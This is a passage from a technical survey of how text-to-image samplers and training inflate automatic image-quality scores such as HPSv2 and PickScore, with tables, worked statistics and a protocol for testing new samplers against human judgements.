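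MIRA's lead was smaller in other settings. In separate human studies with HPSv2 as the target, its win rate was 55.75 per cent against DNO on Stable Diffusion XL and 63.35 per cent against ReNO on SDXL-Turbo. Each study used 50 prompts, so its lead over DNO is uncertain. GPT-4o also compared MIRA with search methods given the same time per image. For the aesthetic score, MIRA's win rate was 53 per cent against best-of-50 but only 38 per cent against DAS, the particle method that corrects for its own gradient steps.

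Zhai and colleagues also report that DNO's aesthetic score rises steeply with the number of sampling steps while MIRA's stays flat. Each extra step gives DNO another set of noise values to adjust, so its score would rise whether the pictures were getting better or worse. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence of over-optimisation than they suggest.

### Several scores at once

ReNO's other protection is to combine several scores, on the assumption that they are unlikely to all overrate the same image. Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *CARINOX*. They checked twelve scores against human ratings and kept the four that most often ranked among the top three in a category: HPS, ImageReward, and two that use another model's answers to questions about the image (DA Score and VQA Score). CARINOX gives all four a weight of 1 and limits each score's gradient to a length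 of 0.01, so no score can dominate. It optimises five random noises for 50 iterations each, with ReNO's length penalty, and keeps the image with the highest total.

Human annotators rated how well the pictures matched 200 prompts, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. CARINO is the same method with a single starting noise:

| Method | SD-Turbo | SDXL-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.46 | 0.62 |
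| ReNO | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| CARINO | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| CARINOX | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ReNO's developers had no part in the study, so these ratings also independently confirm that its gains in following the prompt are real. However, the annotators did not rate appearance, so garish colour or odd textures would not have counted against any method.

Tests with one score at a time show why the combination helps. On T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench, optimising a single score raised SD-Turbo's average from 0.40 to between 0.47 and 0.53, while optimising all four raised it to 0.55. DA Score alone gave the best results for colour and shape, at 0.86 and 0.81, but did worse than the combination on counting. Part of its lead may come from errors it shares with the benchmark, which also judges colour and shape by asking a model questions. Kasaei and colleagues chose their four scores using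 human ratings from this benchmark, so the gains on HRS, a benchmark that played no part in that choice, are more convincing. On HRS, SD-Turbo rose from 0.28 to 0.35 with ReNO and to 0.46 with CARINOX.

CARINOX may owe some of its stability to the shortened gradients. By the published formulas, four gradients of length 0.01 can move the noise by at most 0.04 units per iteration, or 2 units in 50 iterations, while a typical noise vector is 128 units long. This restricts the noise much more than the length penalty does, since the penalty would allow the vector to turn in any direction as long as its length stayed typical.

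### Prevention or delay

A score R can be split into quality Q and error E, so that R = Q + E. At the point where quality peaks, the gradient of Q is zero, so the gradient of R comes entirely from E. Unless the gradient of E is also zero there, the optimiser keeps going and the images get worse.

Averaging several scores makes the error part smaller. If four scores have error gradients of equal length that point in unrelated directions, the average has an error gradient half as long. The optimiser still passes the peak, but more slowly. Kasaei and colleagues found that benchmark results improved up to about 50 iterations, then levelled off and in some categories fell slightly. They made 50 the default, so the method includes early stopping.

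A penalty can stop the optimiser for good at the point where its pull balances that of the score. That point depends on the weight chosen for the penalty, so it need not match the peak in quality. In MIRA, raising the weight β lowered the target score and raised the CLIP score, and Zhai and colleagues note that stopping early has the same effect. DNO's penalty held HPSv2 and PickScore steady in its developers' tests, but people still judged against it in the MIRA study, which used twice as many sampling steps. Of the noise penalties, the one from Hwang and colleagues has the best evidence of doing more than delaying the problem, since its held-out scores held up for 500 iterations. No published study has asked people to compare those pictures with ones from an optimiser stopped early at the same score.

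*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, makes the same criticism of early stopping. It cites a 2024 method by Eyring and colleagues, presumably ReNO, as prone to reward hacking, and argues that stopping before the images collapse does not remove the cause of the hacking.

Other recent work aims mainly to reduce the computation the search needs. Becker and colleagues trained a CLIP model that reads the compressed image directly, which cut the running time of ReNO with one CLIP-based score by 21 per cent. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) needs no gradient and searches only the low-frequency part of the noise. This leaves far fewer numbers to adjust and should make fine pixel patterns harder to exploit, though the search can still exploit broad properties such as colour. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image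 Diffusion Models* (2026) aims to avoid backpropagation through the denoising network, the most computationally demanding part of DNO.

*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) moves noise optimisation into training, where a model learns to correct the noise in advance. Combined with best-of-50, the method used 100 network runs to match or beat the scores of methods that use 800. The gains were measured on the same scores that were being optimised.

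## Ways of detecting inflated scores

Researchers have checked for inflated scores in six main ways, and each can miss problems that another would catch.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out metric | a gain confined to the score that the sampler used | an error that both scores share |
| Control matched in strength | whether plain CFG with an equal push gets the same gain | errors unrelated to guidance strength |
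| Edit that changes one property | whether the score responds to that property | whether people respond in the same way |
| Drift from the original model | how far a sampler has moved the images | whether the images got better or worse |
| Artefact detector | a rise in visible faults | faults of other kinds, or a poor match to the prompt |
| Human comparison | which pictures people prefer | loss of variety, and small differences if the study is small |

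*Guidance Matters* uses matched comparisons and recoloured photographs. Such controls and edits can rule out an explanation for a higher score without showing which pictures are better.

Drift measures such as MIRA's need no preference data, but a small drift doesn't guarantee that the pictures are sound. Suppose a fault appears in a share p of the original model's images and a share q of the sampler's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions must then be at least

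q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A divergence of 0.1 nats, about half that of best-of-2, still allows a fault to rise from 1 to 8 per cent of images. A large divergence can also result from a real improvement. If a model draws six keys correctly 5 per cent of the time, a sampler that always gets them right must have a divergence of at least 3 nats.

### Held-out metrics with shared errors

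A held-out metric is most useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the suspect score. The errors of HPSv2, PickScore and CLIP score are closely related, because all three are built on CLIP networks trained on web captions. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the pretrained CLIP's capacity limits all such models. If CLIP is poor at counting branches, some fine-tuning on general preferences may not fix that.

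Suppose a new sampler leaves quality unchanged, and the average of each score shifts by a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. If the errors are independent, all three scores rise with a probability of 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. If they are jointly normal and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the probability is

1/8 + 3 · arcsin(ρ) / (4π)

If the errors in the three scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, an invented value, about 35 per cent of samplers that don't change quality would still raise all three scores. Averaging the scores hardly helps. If each error has a variance of 1, the average has a variance of (1 + 2ρ)/3, which is 0.87 here, compared with 0.33 for independent errors. The three scores together are therefore worth about 1.15 independent ones. If a sampler also pushes the shared part of the error upward, all three scores are even more likely to rise together.

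Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, found a kind of image on which all three scores fail. In one of their pairs, the prompt calls for an animal beside a pond and a single small branch behind it. The picture that follows the prompt shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. On 900 such pairs, the correct picture won this often (in per cent):

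| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 25 | 28 | 32 |
| PickScore | 32 | 34 | 31 |
| HPSv2 | 25 | 38 | 38 |
| ImageReward | 52 | 48 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 51 | 54 |
| Majority of human annotators | 91 | 86 | 82 |

Roy and colleagues report each score's accuracy but not how often the scores failed together. The accuracies are still enough to calculate a minimum for how often a majority vote would fail. On the animal pairs, CLIP score, PickScore and HPSv2 had error rates of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.75, which add up to an average of 2.18 errors per pair. If two or three of the scores were wrong on a share m of the pairs, the average could be at most 3m + (1 − m), so m is at least 0.59. A majority vote of the three would therefore have chosen the wrong picture for at least 59 per cent of the animal pairs.

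These pairs are deliberately hard, and the two pictures differ in both the animal and the detail. A score that barely responds to the number of branches will fail if it has even a slight preference for cats. Liu and colleagues measured average accuracies of about 70 per cent for both PickScore and HPSv2 on four collections of ordinary human choices. The scores are therefore useful on typical images, but agreement between them is weak evidence once a sampler starts producing unusual ones.

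### Artefacts from training on scores

The most detailed study of visible faults concerns training, which changes a model's weights, and not sampling. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a model that builds pictures from discrete codes instead of by diffusion. In reinforcement learning, the model generates images, a score (the reward) rates them, and an update to the weights makes highly rated images more likely. They trained separate copies of the model with four rewards:

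- HPSv2
- GDino, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image fits its prompt
- HPSv2 and GDino together

Training lasted about 3,000 steps, with results measured on eight scores. Each model improved mainly on scores related to its own reward. HPSv2 and aesthetic scores fell in the GDino and ORM runs. The HPSv2 run improved on both but got worse at placing objects and matching the prompt, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. PickScore did not rise consistently under any reward, including HPSv2. A related held-out metric can therefore still reveal a problem when it fails to rise, even though a rise would prove little.

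Some faults in the pictures depended on the reward. HPSv2 led to vivid, oversaturated scenes, and the other two single rewards led to simple compositions centred on the requested objects. Structural artefacts appeared under all four rewards: bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and in one case a human body merged with a bear's head.

Combining HPSv2 and GDino gave steadier, moderate gains on both kinds of score, but the oversaturation and structural faults remained. A sum of scores can only penalise a fault that affects at least one of the scores, and GDino can detect a racket without detecting that it is bent.

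Hong and colleagues tested this directly by collecting 202 pairs of images. Each pair has one clean image and one with artefacts labelled by people, both for the same prompt. The accuracy figures in the table count a tie as half a correct answer.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
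| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

On the 202 pairs, HPSv2 did no better than chance. The aesthetic score did worse than chance, by more than random variation would easily explain. UnifiedReward gave equal scores to both images in almost half the pairs. In the other 110, it was right 86 times (78 per cent), nearly as good as the purpose-built detector in the last row.

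### ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward is that detector, and Hong and colleagues built it without training a network. They give an image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and ask whether it contains unrealistic artefacts. The score compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

ArtifactReward = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

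The wording of the question does the work, and a search chose it using about 200 labelled images:

1. Start with a plain question about unrealistic artefacts.
2. Run it on the labelled images and collect those that the model gets wrong.
3. Have a language model explain a sample of the mistakes and rewrite the question accordingly.
4. Keep the versions that give the correct answers the highest probability, and repeat from step 2.

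The finished question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to the other rewards and repeated the training. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge, GPT-4o gave these marks to the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

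| Reward in training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPSv2 and GDino | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPSv2, GDino and ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every comparison but lowered aesthetics, probably because it reduced the vivid colour. The table only partly supports the claim that training on HPSv2 ruins pictures. Realism fell for the larger model but rose well above the starting point for the smaller one, despite the artefacts. GPT-4o's prompt-matching score for the smaller model also rose after HPSv2 training, from 0.242 to 0.296, while the automatic alignment scores fell, so at least one of these measures must be wrong.

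The improvements were smaller and less consistent on a second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned language models as judges. Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 and GDino slightly lowered the larger model's score for perceived quality, from 0.462 to 0.456.

The evidence for ArtifactReward has some gaps. Hong and colleagues do not describe a separate test set, so the 80 per cent accuracy may partly reflect images that the search had already used to improve the question. Only AI models judged the retrained models, and no human study checked whether people found the results more realistic. The detector also never receives the prompt, so a perfect picture of a horse would score well even if the user had asked for a cow. Once ArtifactReward is part of a model's reward, it is no longer a held-out metric for that model.

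### Unrequested people and animation

Some failures leave no artefacts. Liu and colleagues built a reward model on top of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that scores the compressed image without turning it into pixels. They trained the same diffusion model to raise that reward and kept PickScore as a held-out metric. Both scores rose at first, but PickScore later levelled off or fell. By step 780, people were appearing in example images whose prompts hadn't mentioned any, and the examples had drifted towards animation or illustration when the prompt didn't ask for a realistic style.

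Such pictures could get a perfect score from an artefact detector, since a well-drawn person in a landscape is not a distortion, even if the prompt didn't mention one. Simple counts would work better, such as the share of images that contain people when the prompts mention none. Liu and colleagues report that penalising drift from the original model stabilised training and delayed these failures.

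### What carries over from training to sampling

A finished image is scored the same way however it was made, so the test on 202 pairs also applies to selection. Suppose half of a model's images have artefacts and the pairs are typical. In best-of-2, a quarter of the draws contain two flawed images and half contain one flawed image and one without artefacts. Selecting by aesthetic score would then return a flawed image 54 per cent of the time, slightly more often than random choice. Selecting by ImageReward would lower the rate to 41 per cent.

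The two studies of training show which faults to look for in a sampler's images, but not how common or severe they will be. Over thousands of updates, training can make a fault common even if the original model almost never produced it, whereas best-of-N can make a fault at most N times as likely. Samplers that follow a score's gradient or optimise the starting noise have no such limit, so their effect may be closer to that of training. However, they start afresh for each prompt, so a fault cannot build up from one prompt to the next.

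### Human comparison as a measurement

Human judgements can be unreliable too, and few papers give enough detail for readers to check them. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues) reviewed 37 text-to-image papers, mostly from 2017 to 2022, and found that only 20 included a human evaluation. Of those, 18 gave the number of images or prompts, four gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

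Agreement between raters depends heavily on the question. Otani and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With general questions and labels, such as quality from "very poor" to "very good", α was 0.18 for quality and 0.07 for the match to the caption. More specific wording raised it to 0.39 and 0.26. However, the new quality question asked whether the picture looked like a real photograph. That is easier to agree on, but it doesn't measure which picture people like.

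The choice of raters can also hide a real difference. In a test on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, raters scored Stable Diffusion pictures and real photographs for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters who had passed only an age and experience filter gave the Stable Diffusion pictures an average of 3.81 and the photographs 4.78, a gap of 0.97. Raters with the site's "Master" status gave them 2.65 and 4.58, a gap of 1.93, and took about twice as long per task. A study that finds no difference between two samplers may therefore have missed one because its raters were careless.

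Comparing methods takes more prompts when their scores are closer together. Otani and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller sets from 1,000 captions and concluded that ranking four models consistently took more than 100 prompts, though elsewhere in the paper they put the figure at more than 500. Two samplers on one model will usually score closer together than four different models, so comparing them requires more.

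Recent studies have better controls against bias but are often small. *SCALE* (2026), which proposes a way of generating images without guidance, used a blind test that hid the methods' names, randomised left and right and allowed ties. Twenty people each judged 15 pairs, giving 300 votes. If the votes were independent, the standard error of a win rate near 50 per cent would be 2.9 points. But one person's votes tend to reflect one taste. With a correlation of ρ between votes from the same person and m votes each, the variance grows by a factor of

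1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Even ρ = 0.05 gives a factor of 1.7 here, so the 300 votes would be equivalent to about 176 independent ones, and the standard error would be 3.8 points.

The way images are shown to human raters can favour certain faults. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) showed participants six anonymous images in random order and had them pick one to three. It reports, without figures, that people tended to pick the most distinctive picture over the one that best fitted the prompt. A method could exploit this tendency, because an oversaturated picture stands out among five ordinary ones. Showing two pictures at a time and asking about prompt match separately from overall preference should reduce the problem.

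### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models are cheaper than people and can answer more specific questions than a preference model, but they miss obvious errors. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) generated good images for 750 prompts and then edited them to introduce mistakes, such as a misspelt sign or a shadow that fell towards the light. Human annotators checked the edits. The researchers then tested four vision-language models as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5.

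When the judges scored each image separately, 32 to 56 per cent of the errors left the score unchanged, depending on the judge and its instructions. When they saw the good and the flawed image together, they failed to choose the good one in 18 to 36 per cent of cases. Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest to detect. In some cases a judge described the error in its written explanation but didn't lower the score.

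Judges that compare images side by side often pick a winner when there is none. Khan and colleagues also made harmless edits, which should leave both images equally good, but the judges rated them as equal in only 11 to 35 per cent of cases. Telling Gemini which aspects to compare reduced the share of real errors it missed from 32 to 18 per cent, but also lowered its rate of correct verdicts on harmless edits from 27 to 14 per cent. Gemini was the best judge in most comparisons, though it may have had an advantage because the same model had written the instructions for the edits.

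These results suggest more caution about Gemini's scores in the best-of-N experiments on FLUX than about GPT-4o's comparisons of MIRA and DNO, because Gemini scored each image on its own. However, the errors that Khan and colleagues introduced mostly concern content, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model judge would detect oversaturation.

GPT-5 also gave separate marks, and its results on pairs like the cockroach and cat were between 51 and 56 per cent. These results may understate its ability, because Roy and colleagues count a tie as a failure and a judge that gives round marks will often produce ties. Even so, GPT-5 can't replace human judges on such pairs.

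Earlier evidence also points to biases of style. Khan and colleagues list a preference for certain visual styles and for eye-catching features among the known problems, and cite several papers on the subject, including *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, a 2025 paper on visual biases by Yerin Hwang and colleagues. A judge with those biases could favour the same vivid pictures as HPSv2 does. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) found that model judges often pay little attention to the image and choose the more informative answer, even when they can recognise that it contradicts the picture. Those judges compared written answers about images, so the finding may not hold for comparisons of generated pictures.

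### A protocol for testing a new sampler

Suppose a paper claims that a new sampler raises HPSv2 by 0.6 on Stable Diffusion XL, compared with plain CFG at ω = 5.5. If a one-point difference means the same in HPSv2 as in PickScore, people should prefer the new sampler's pictures about 65 per cent of the time. The sampler takes 50 steps and runs the network three times per step. An independent team could test the claim as follows.

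1. **Fix the model, seeds and computation.** Use the same weights, numerical precision, noise schedule and scoring software for every run. Give both methods the same starting noise for each prompt, as the experiments in *Guidance as Variance Matching* do. The new sampler needs 150 network runs per image and CFG needs two per step, so CFG gets 75 steps. If the sampler uses a score to choose or steer images, add a best-of-N baseline with the same score and the same computation.

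2. **Match the guidance strength.** Measure the sampler's effective guidance scale, ωᵉ, and run plain CFG at that scale. If the gain disappears, stronger guidance explains it.

3. **Report a sweep.** On a set of tuning prompts, run CFG at scales of 3, 5.5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, and the new sampler at several strengths of its own. Publish every score at every setting. Choose the best setting for each method by a rule fixed in advance, then use only new prompts for the remaining steps.

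4. **Use unrelated scores.** HPSv2 is the claim under test, and PickScore adds little independent support. GenEval's object checks and an artefact detector are better choices. HPSv3, which shares some of HPSv2's data, falls somewhere in between. Name the scores before looking at the results.

5. **Measure diversity.** For 100 prompts, draw ten images with each method. Compute the average of 1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over the 45 pairs of images for each prompt, where v is an image's feature vector from a network such as DINO. Compare the result with CFG at ωᵉ, because stronger guidance reduces variety with any method.

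6. **Run a blind human comparison.** Show raters the new sampler's picture next to one from CFG at its best setting, with the names hidden and the sides random. Ask which fits the prompt better and which they prefer overall, and allow ties. Report the exact wording, how the team screened the raters, and their agreement.

The sample size for the last step follows from the smallest win rate worth detecting, p. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level, the number of prompts is

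n = [1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

This gives about 194 prompts for p = 0.6 and about 783 for p = 0.55. The team could use 800 prompts with three raters each, for a total of 2,400 judgements. Each prompt's three answers are averaged into one result, so that extra raters aren't counted as extra prompts. A limit of 40 judgements per person would require at least 60 raters. Resampling both prompts and raters when calculating the margin of error accounts for differences in taste. At 18 seconds per judgement, the median time for a rating task in Otani and colleagues' main study, the comparison would take raters about 12 hours in total.

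Suppose the new sampler wins 66 per cent of the HPSv2 comparisons with the best CFG setting, but people prefer its pictures only 52 per cent of the time. With 800 prompts, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, or somewhat more if raters' tastes differ a lot, so the true preference probably lies between 48 and 56 per cent. The sampler might still be slightly better than CFG, but most of its lead on HPSv2 would be scoring error.

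## Can one number measure image quality?

A user of a text-to-image model may care about at least five qualities. Each picture should match the prompt, look realistic if the prompt asks for a photograph, appeal to the viewer, and be free of faults such as a sixth finger. A set of pictures for one prompt should also show some variety.

### Why single-picture scores miss variety

Let q(x) be the probability that a sampler returns picture x for some prompt, and R(x) the picture's score. The average score is then

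Σ q(x) · R(x)

The average score can never exceed the score of the best picture, and a sampler can maximize it by returning that picture every time. Suppose one sampler draws ten different posters with an average quality of 8, while another returns the same poster, of quality 9, ten times. The second sampler has the higher average, even if the score R measures quality perfectly.

To measure variety, a score has to compare pictures with each other, for example through the average distance D between two pictures for the same prompt. Adding λ · D to the average score, where λ is the weight given to variety, still produces one number. If D is 0.5 for the varied sampler and 0 for the repetitive one, the two tie at λ = 2. A designer looking for ideas would want a higher λ, and someone who needs a single illustration would set it to zero.

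FID responds to variety but combines it with other qualities in one number. In one dimension, if the real images have a standard deviation of 1, either shifting the average of the generated images by 0.5 or halving their spread gives a distance of 0.25.

Optimising a per-image score can also make the people in the pictures less varied. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a study of demographic bias in these scores, used ReNO to optimise images for HPS and for ImageReward. Pictures of varied people converged on White subjects, a change that can't be seen in any single picture.

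### How often preference models agree with people

Preference models are usually tested on pairs of images for which people have chosen a winner. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the winner higher, so guessing gives 50 per cent. In the HPSv3 paper, Ma and colleagues report these accuracies (in per cent) on four test sets. HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the datasets used to train HPSv2 and HPSv3. MPS is the Multi-dimensional Preference Score, a CLIP-based model from 2024.

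| Score | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| Aesthetic score | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| MPS | 64.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |

The aesthetic score never uses the prompt, yet it predicts 76.8 per cent of the choices in HPDv2, more than ImageReward does. Looks alone evidently explain most choices in that set, so HPSv2's 83.3 per cent says little about how well it judges prompt match. HPSv2 also loses 18 points on HPDv3, which adds pictures from newer models and high-quality photographs. HPSv3 loses only 8.5, though it has the advantage of having learned from the same dataset. (The paper's text puts HPSv3's margin over HPSv2 on HPDv3 at 19.3 per cent, but its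 table gives 11.6 points, or 17.8 per cent.)

Ranking whole models is easier than judging single pairs, because random errors average out over thousands of prompts. Ma and colleagues ranked 11 models by each score. The Spearman correlation with a human ranking was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.30 for CLIP score. With 11 models, putting one model three places out and swapping one pair of neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94. Systematic errors, such as a bias towards saturated colours, do not average out over many prompts.

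### What test accuracy leaves open

Accuracy is an average over the pictures in the test set, so it hardly drops when the score overrates a rare feature, like the one-in-100 quirk in the best-of-N example. A sampler that pushes the score upwards can make that feature common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this as a distribution shift, in which optimisation reaches regions that the preference data hardly constrain.

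Accuracy also depends only on which picture in each pair scores higher. Two scores can rank every test pair the same way and still differ on pictures more saturated than any in the test set, where one score levels off as saturation increases and the other keeps rising.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes training with HPSv2 as the reward, in which the score kept rising while the pictures became severely oversaturated at around step 160. The paper attributes this to how its baseline, GRPO, uses scores. GRPO generates a group of pictures for each prompt and rescales their scores to a standard spread. Scores of 28.50, 28.51, 28.52 and 28.53 become roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, as would 20, 24, 28 and 32. Differences far smaller than the score's error can therefore affect training as much as large ones. Best-of-N also ignores how far ahead the top score is, but choosing wrongly among nearly equal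 pictures does little harm when the choice doesn't feed into further updates.

More accurate preference models do seem to help under moderate optimisation. In Ma and colleagues' test of repeated selection over 100 prompts, people preferred the pictures chosen with HPSv3 to those chosen with ImageReward 87 per cent of the time. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained preference models on different numbers of votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare pictures from competing models. They then used each preference model, together with other rewards, to retrain FLUX.2-dev. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the retrained model beat the original 54 per cent of the time when the preference model was trained on 10,000 votes, 61 per cent with 100,000 and 64 per cent with about 5.6 million.

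HPSv3 still has errors that an optimiser can find. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image generated by a model trained on HPSv3 for a prompt about a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The image gets a high score even though it includes a person the prompt doesn't mention.

### When people's choices mix several qualities

A score that perfectly predicted which images people choose would still mix image quality with whatever else influences their choices. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference, and all of them later rated each face for attractiveness. Between the two real photographs, participants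 tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. This happened under both instructions, though the effect was weaker when participants ranked by quality.

The researchers then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. Attractive generated faces finished 124 Elo points above less attractive photographs, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 67 per cent. In the reverse match, attractive photographs led by only 12 points. But the average gap in attractiveness was 34 points out of 100 in the first match and only 10 in the reverse. A straight line through the two results puts the generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead when attractiveness is equal. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two results, but it suggests that looking like a real photograph had little effect on the rankings.

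Mannering and colleagues also edited real faces along 40 attributes and measured how the scores changed. The strength of the "attractive" edit correlated with HPSv2.1 at 0.68, PickScore at 0.64, HPSv3 at 0.52 and MPS at 0.49, the highest of any attribute for each of these scores. Its correlation with ImageReward was only 0.30. An edit that makes a face more "attractive" probably also makes it younger and smoother, so the test does not fully isolate attractiveness.

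Whether these scores are wrong depends on what they are supposed to measure. They may correctly predict which picture people will choose, but as measurements of image quality they are inflated by something unrelated to how well the sampler renders the image.

### The scoring paradox

Scores built on prompt match have the opposite problem if they mark a picture down for containing more than the prompt describes. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, a paper presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, call this the scoring paradox. They explain it by dividing the information in a picture v into a part shared with the text t and a part that the text doesn't mention:

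I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v | t)

They then approximate the CLIP score as

I(v; t) / √( I(t) · I(v) )

If a prompt contains 10 units of information, a plain picture that shares 8 of them and adds 8 others scores 8/√(10 × 16), or 0.63. A richer picture that shares 9 and adds 27 others scores only 0.47, although it covers more of the prompt. The formula is an analogy, since CLIP calculates the cosine between two vectors, not an amount of information.

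To build a remedy, Ba and colleagues had a language model rewrite 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic in more detail, and newer image models drew pictures from the results. Each new picture joined an existing pair, one picture that a user had preferred and one that the user had rejected. They trained two scores on these sets of three:

- The ICT score measures how much of the prompt a picture contains. For older pictures, its training target is the CLIP similarity divided by a threshold θ, with a maximum of 1. With θ = 0.30, a similarity of 0.24 gives 0.8, and anything above 0.30 gives 1. New pictures always get 1.
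- The HP score ignores the prompt. It learns to put the new picture above the preferred one and the preferred one above the rejected one.

The combined score, ICT-HP, is the product of the two. Its accuracy, next to that of older scores, was (in per cent):

| Score | Preferred over rejected | New over preferred | New over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 64.3 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
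| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 | 86.9 |
| ICT-HP | 66.4 | 100 | 100 |

Only the column for preferred over rejected pictures is based on human choices, and in that column PickScore is well ahead of ICT-HP. The 100 per cent results come from pairs in which the researchers counted the new picture as better because of how they made it. A network could get all of these pairs right by recognising the style of the newer image models. The table also weakens the case for the paradox, because PickScore does not generally mark down rich pictures. It put the richer new picture above the preferred one in 75 per cent of cases, and CLIP score did so in about half.

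The training results support the concern about CLIP. When Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to raise only its CLIP score, its average aesthetic score fell from 6.29 to 5.18. Training on the HP score instead raised the average aesthetic score to 6.45.

Marking a picture down for additions is sometimes correct, as with the person beside the chef's hat. Ban and colleagues therefore sort prompts by how much freedom they leave. A model can reasonably add flowers beside an Impressionist country road, but it shouldn't add objects to a picture meant to be minimalist. They apply their constraint reward, which penalises unrequested content, only to strict prompts. Compared with applying the penalty to every prompt, this raised the win rate over the original FLUX.2-dev from 60 to 64 per cent with their own preference model and from 52 to 58 per cent with PickScore.

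### Different scores for different prompts

Matching a prompt itself involves several skills. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) compared 12 metrics with human ratings of 2,400 pictures from T2I-CompBench++. The table shows the Spearman correlation with the human ratings for the best metric in each category and for three common metrics. DA Score, VQA Score, TIFA and DSG all score a picture by using another model to answer questions about it.

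| What the prompt tests | Best metric | CLIP score | ImageReward | VQA Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | DA Score, 0.772 | 0.282 | 0.580 | 0.678 |
| Shape | ImageReward, 0.520 | 0.291 | 0.520 | 0.405 |
| Texture | ImageReward, 0.734 | 0.535 | 0.734 | 0.701 |
| Position in two dimensions | VQA Score, 0.533 | 0.369 | 0.394 | 0.533 |
| Position in three dimensions | DSG, 0.427 | 0.315 | 0.401 | 0.339 |
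| Other relations, such as holding | HPS, 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.512 | 0.495 |
| Number of objects | TIFA, 0.526 | 0.223 | 0.484 | 0.473 |
| Complex prompts | VQA Score, 0.638 | 0.276 | 0.424 | 0.638 |

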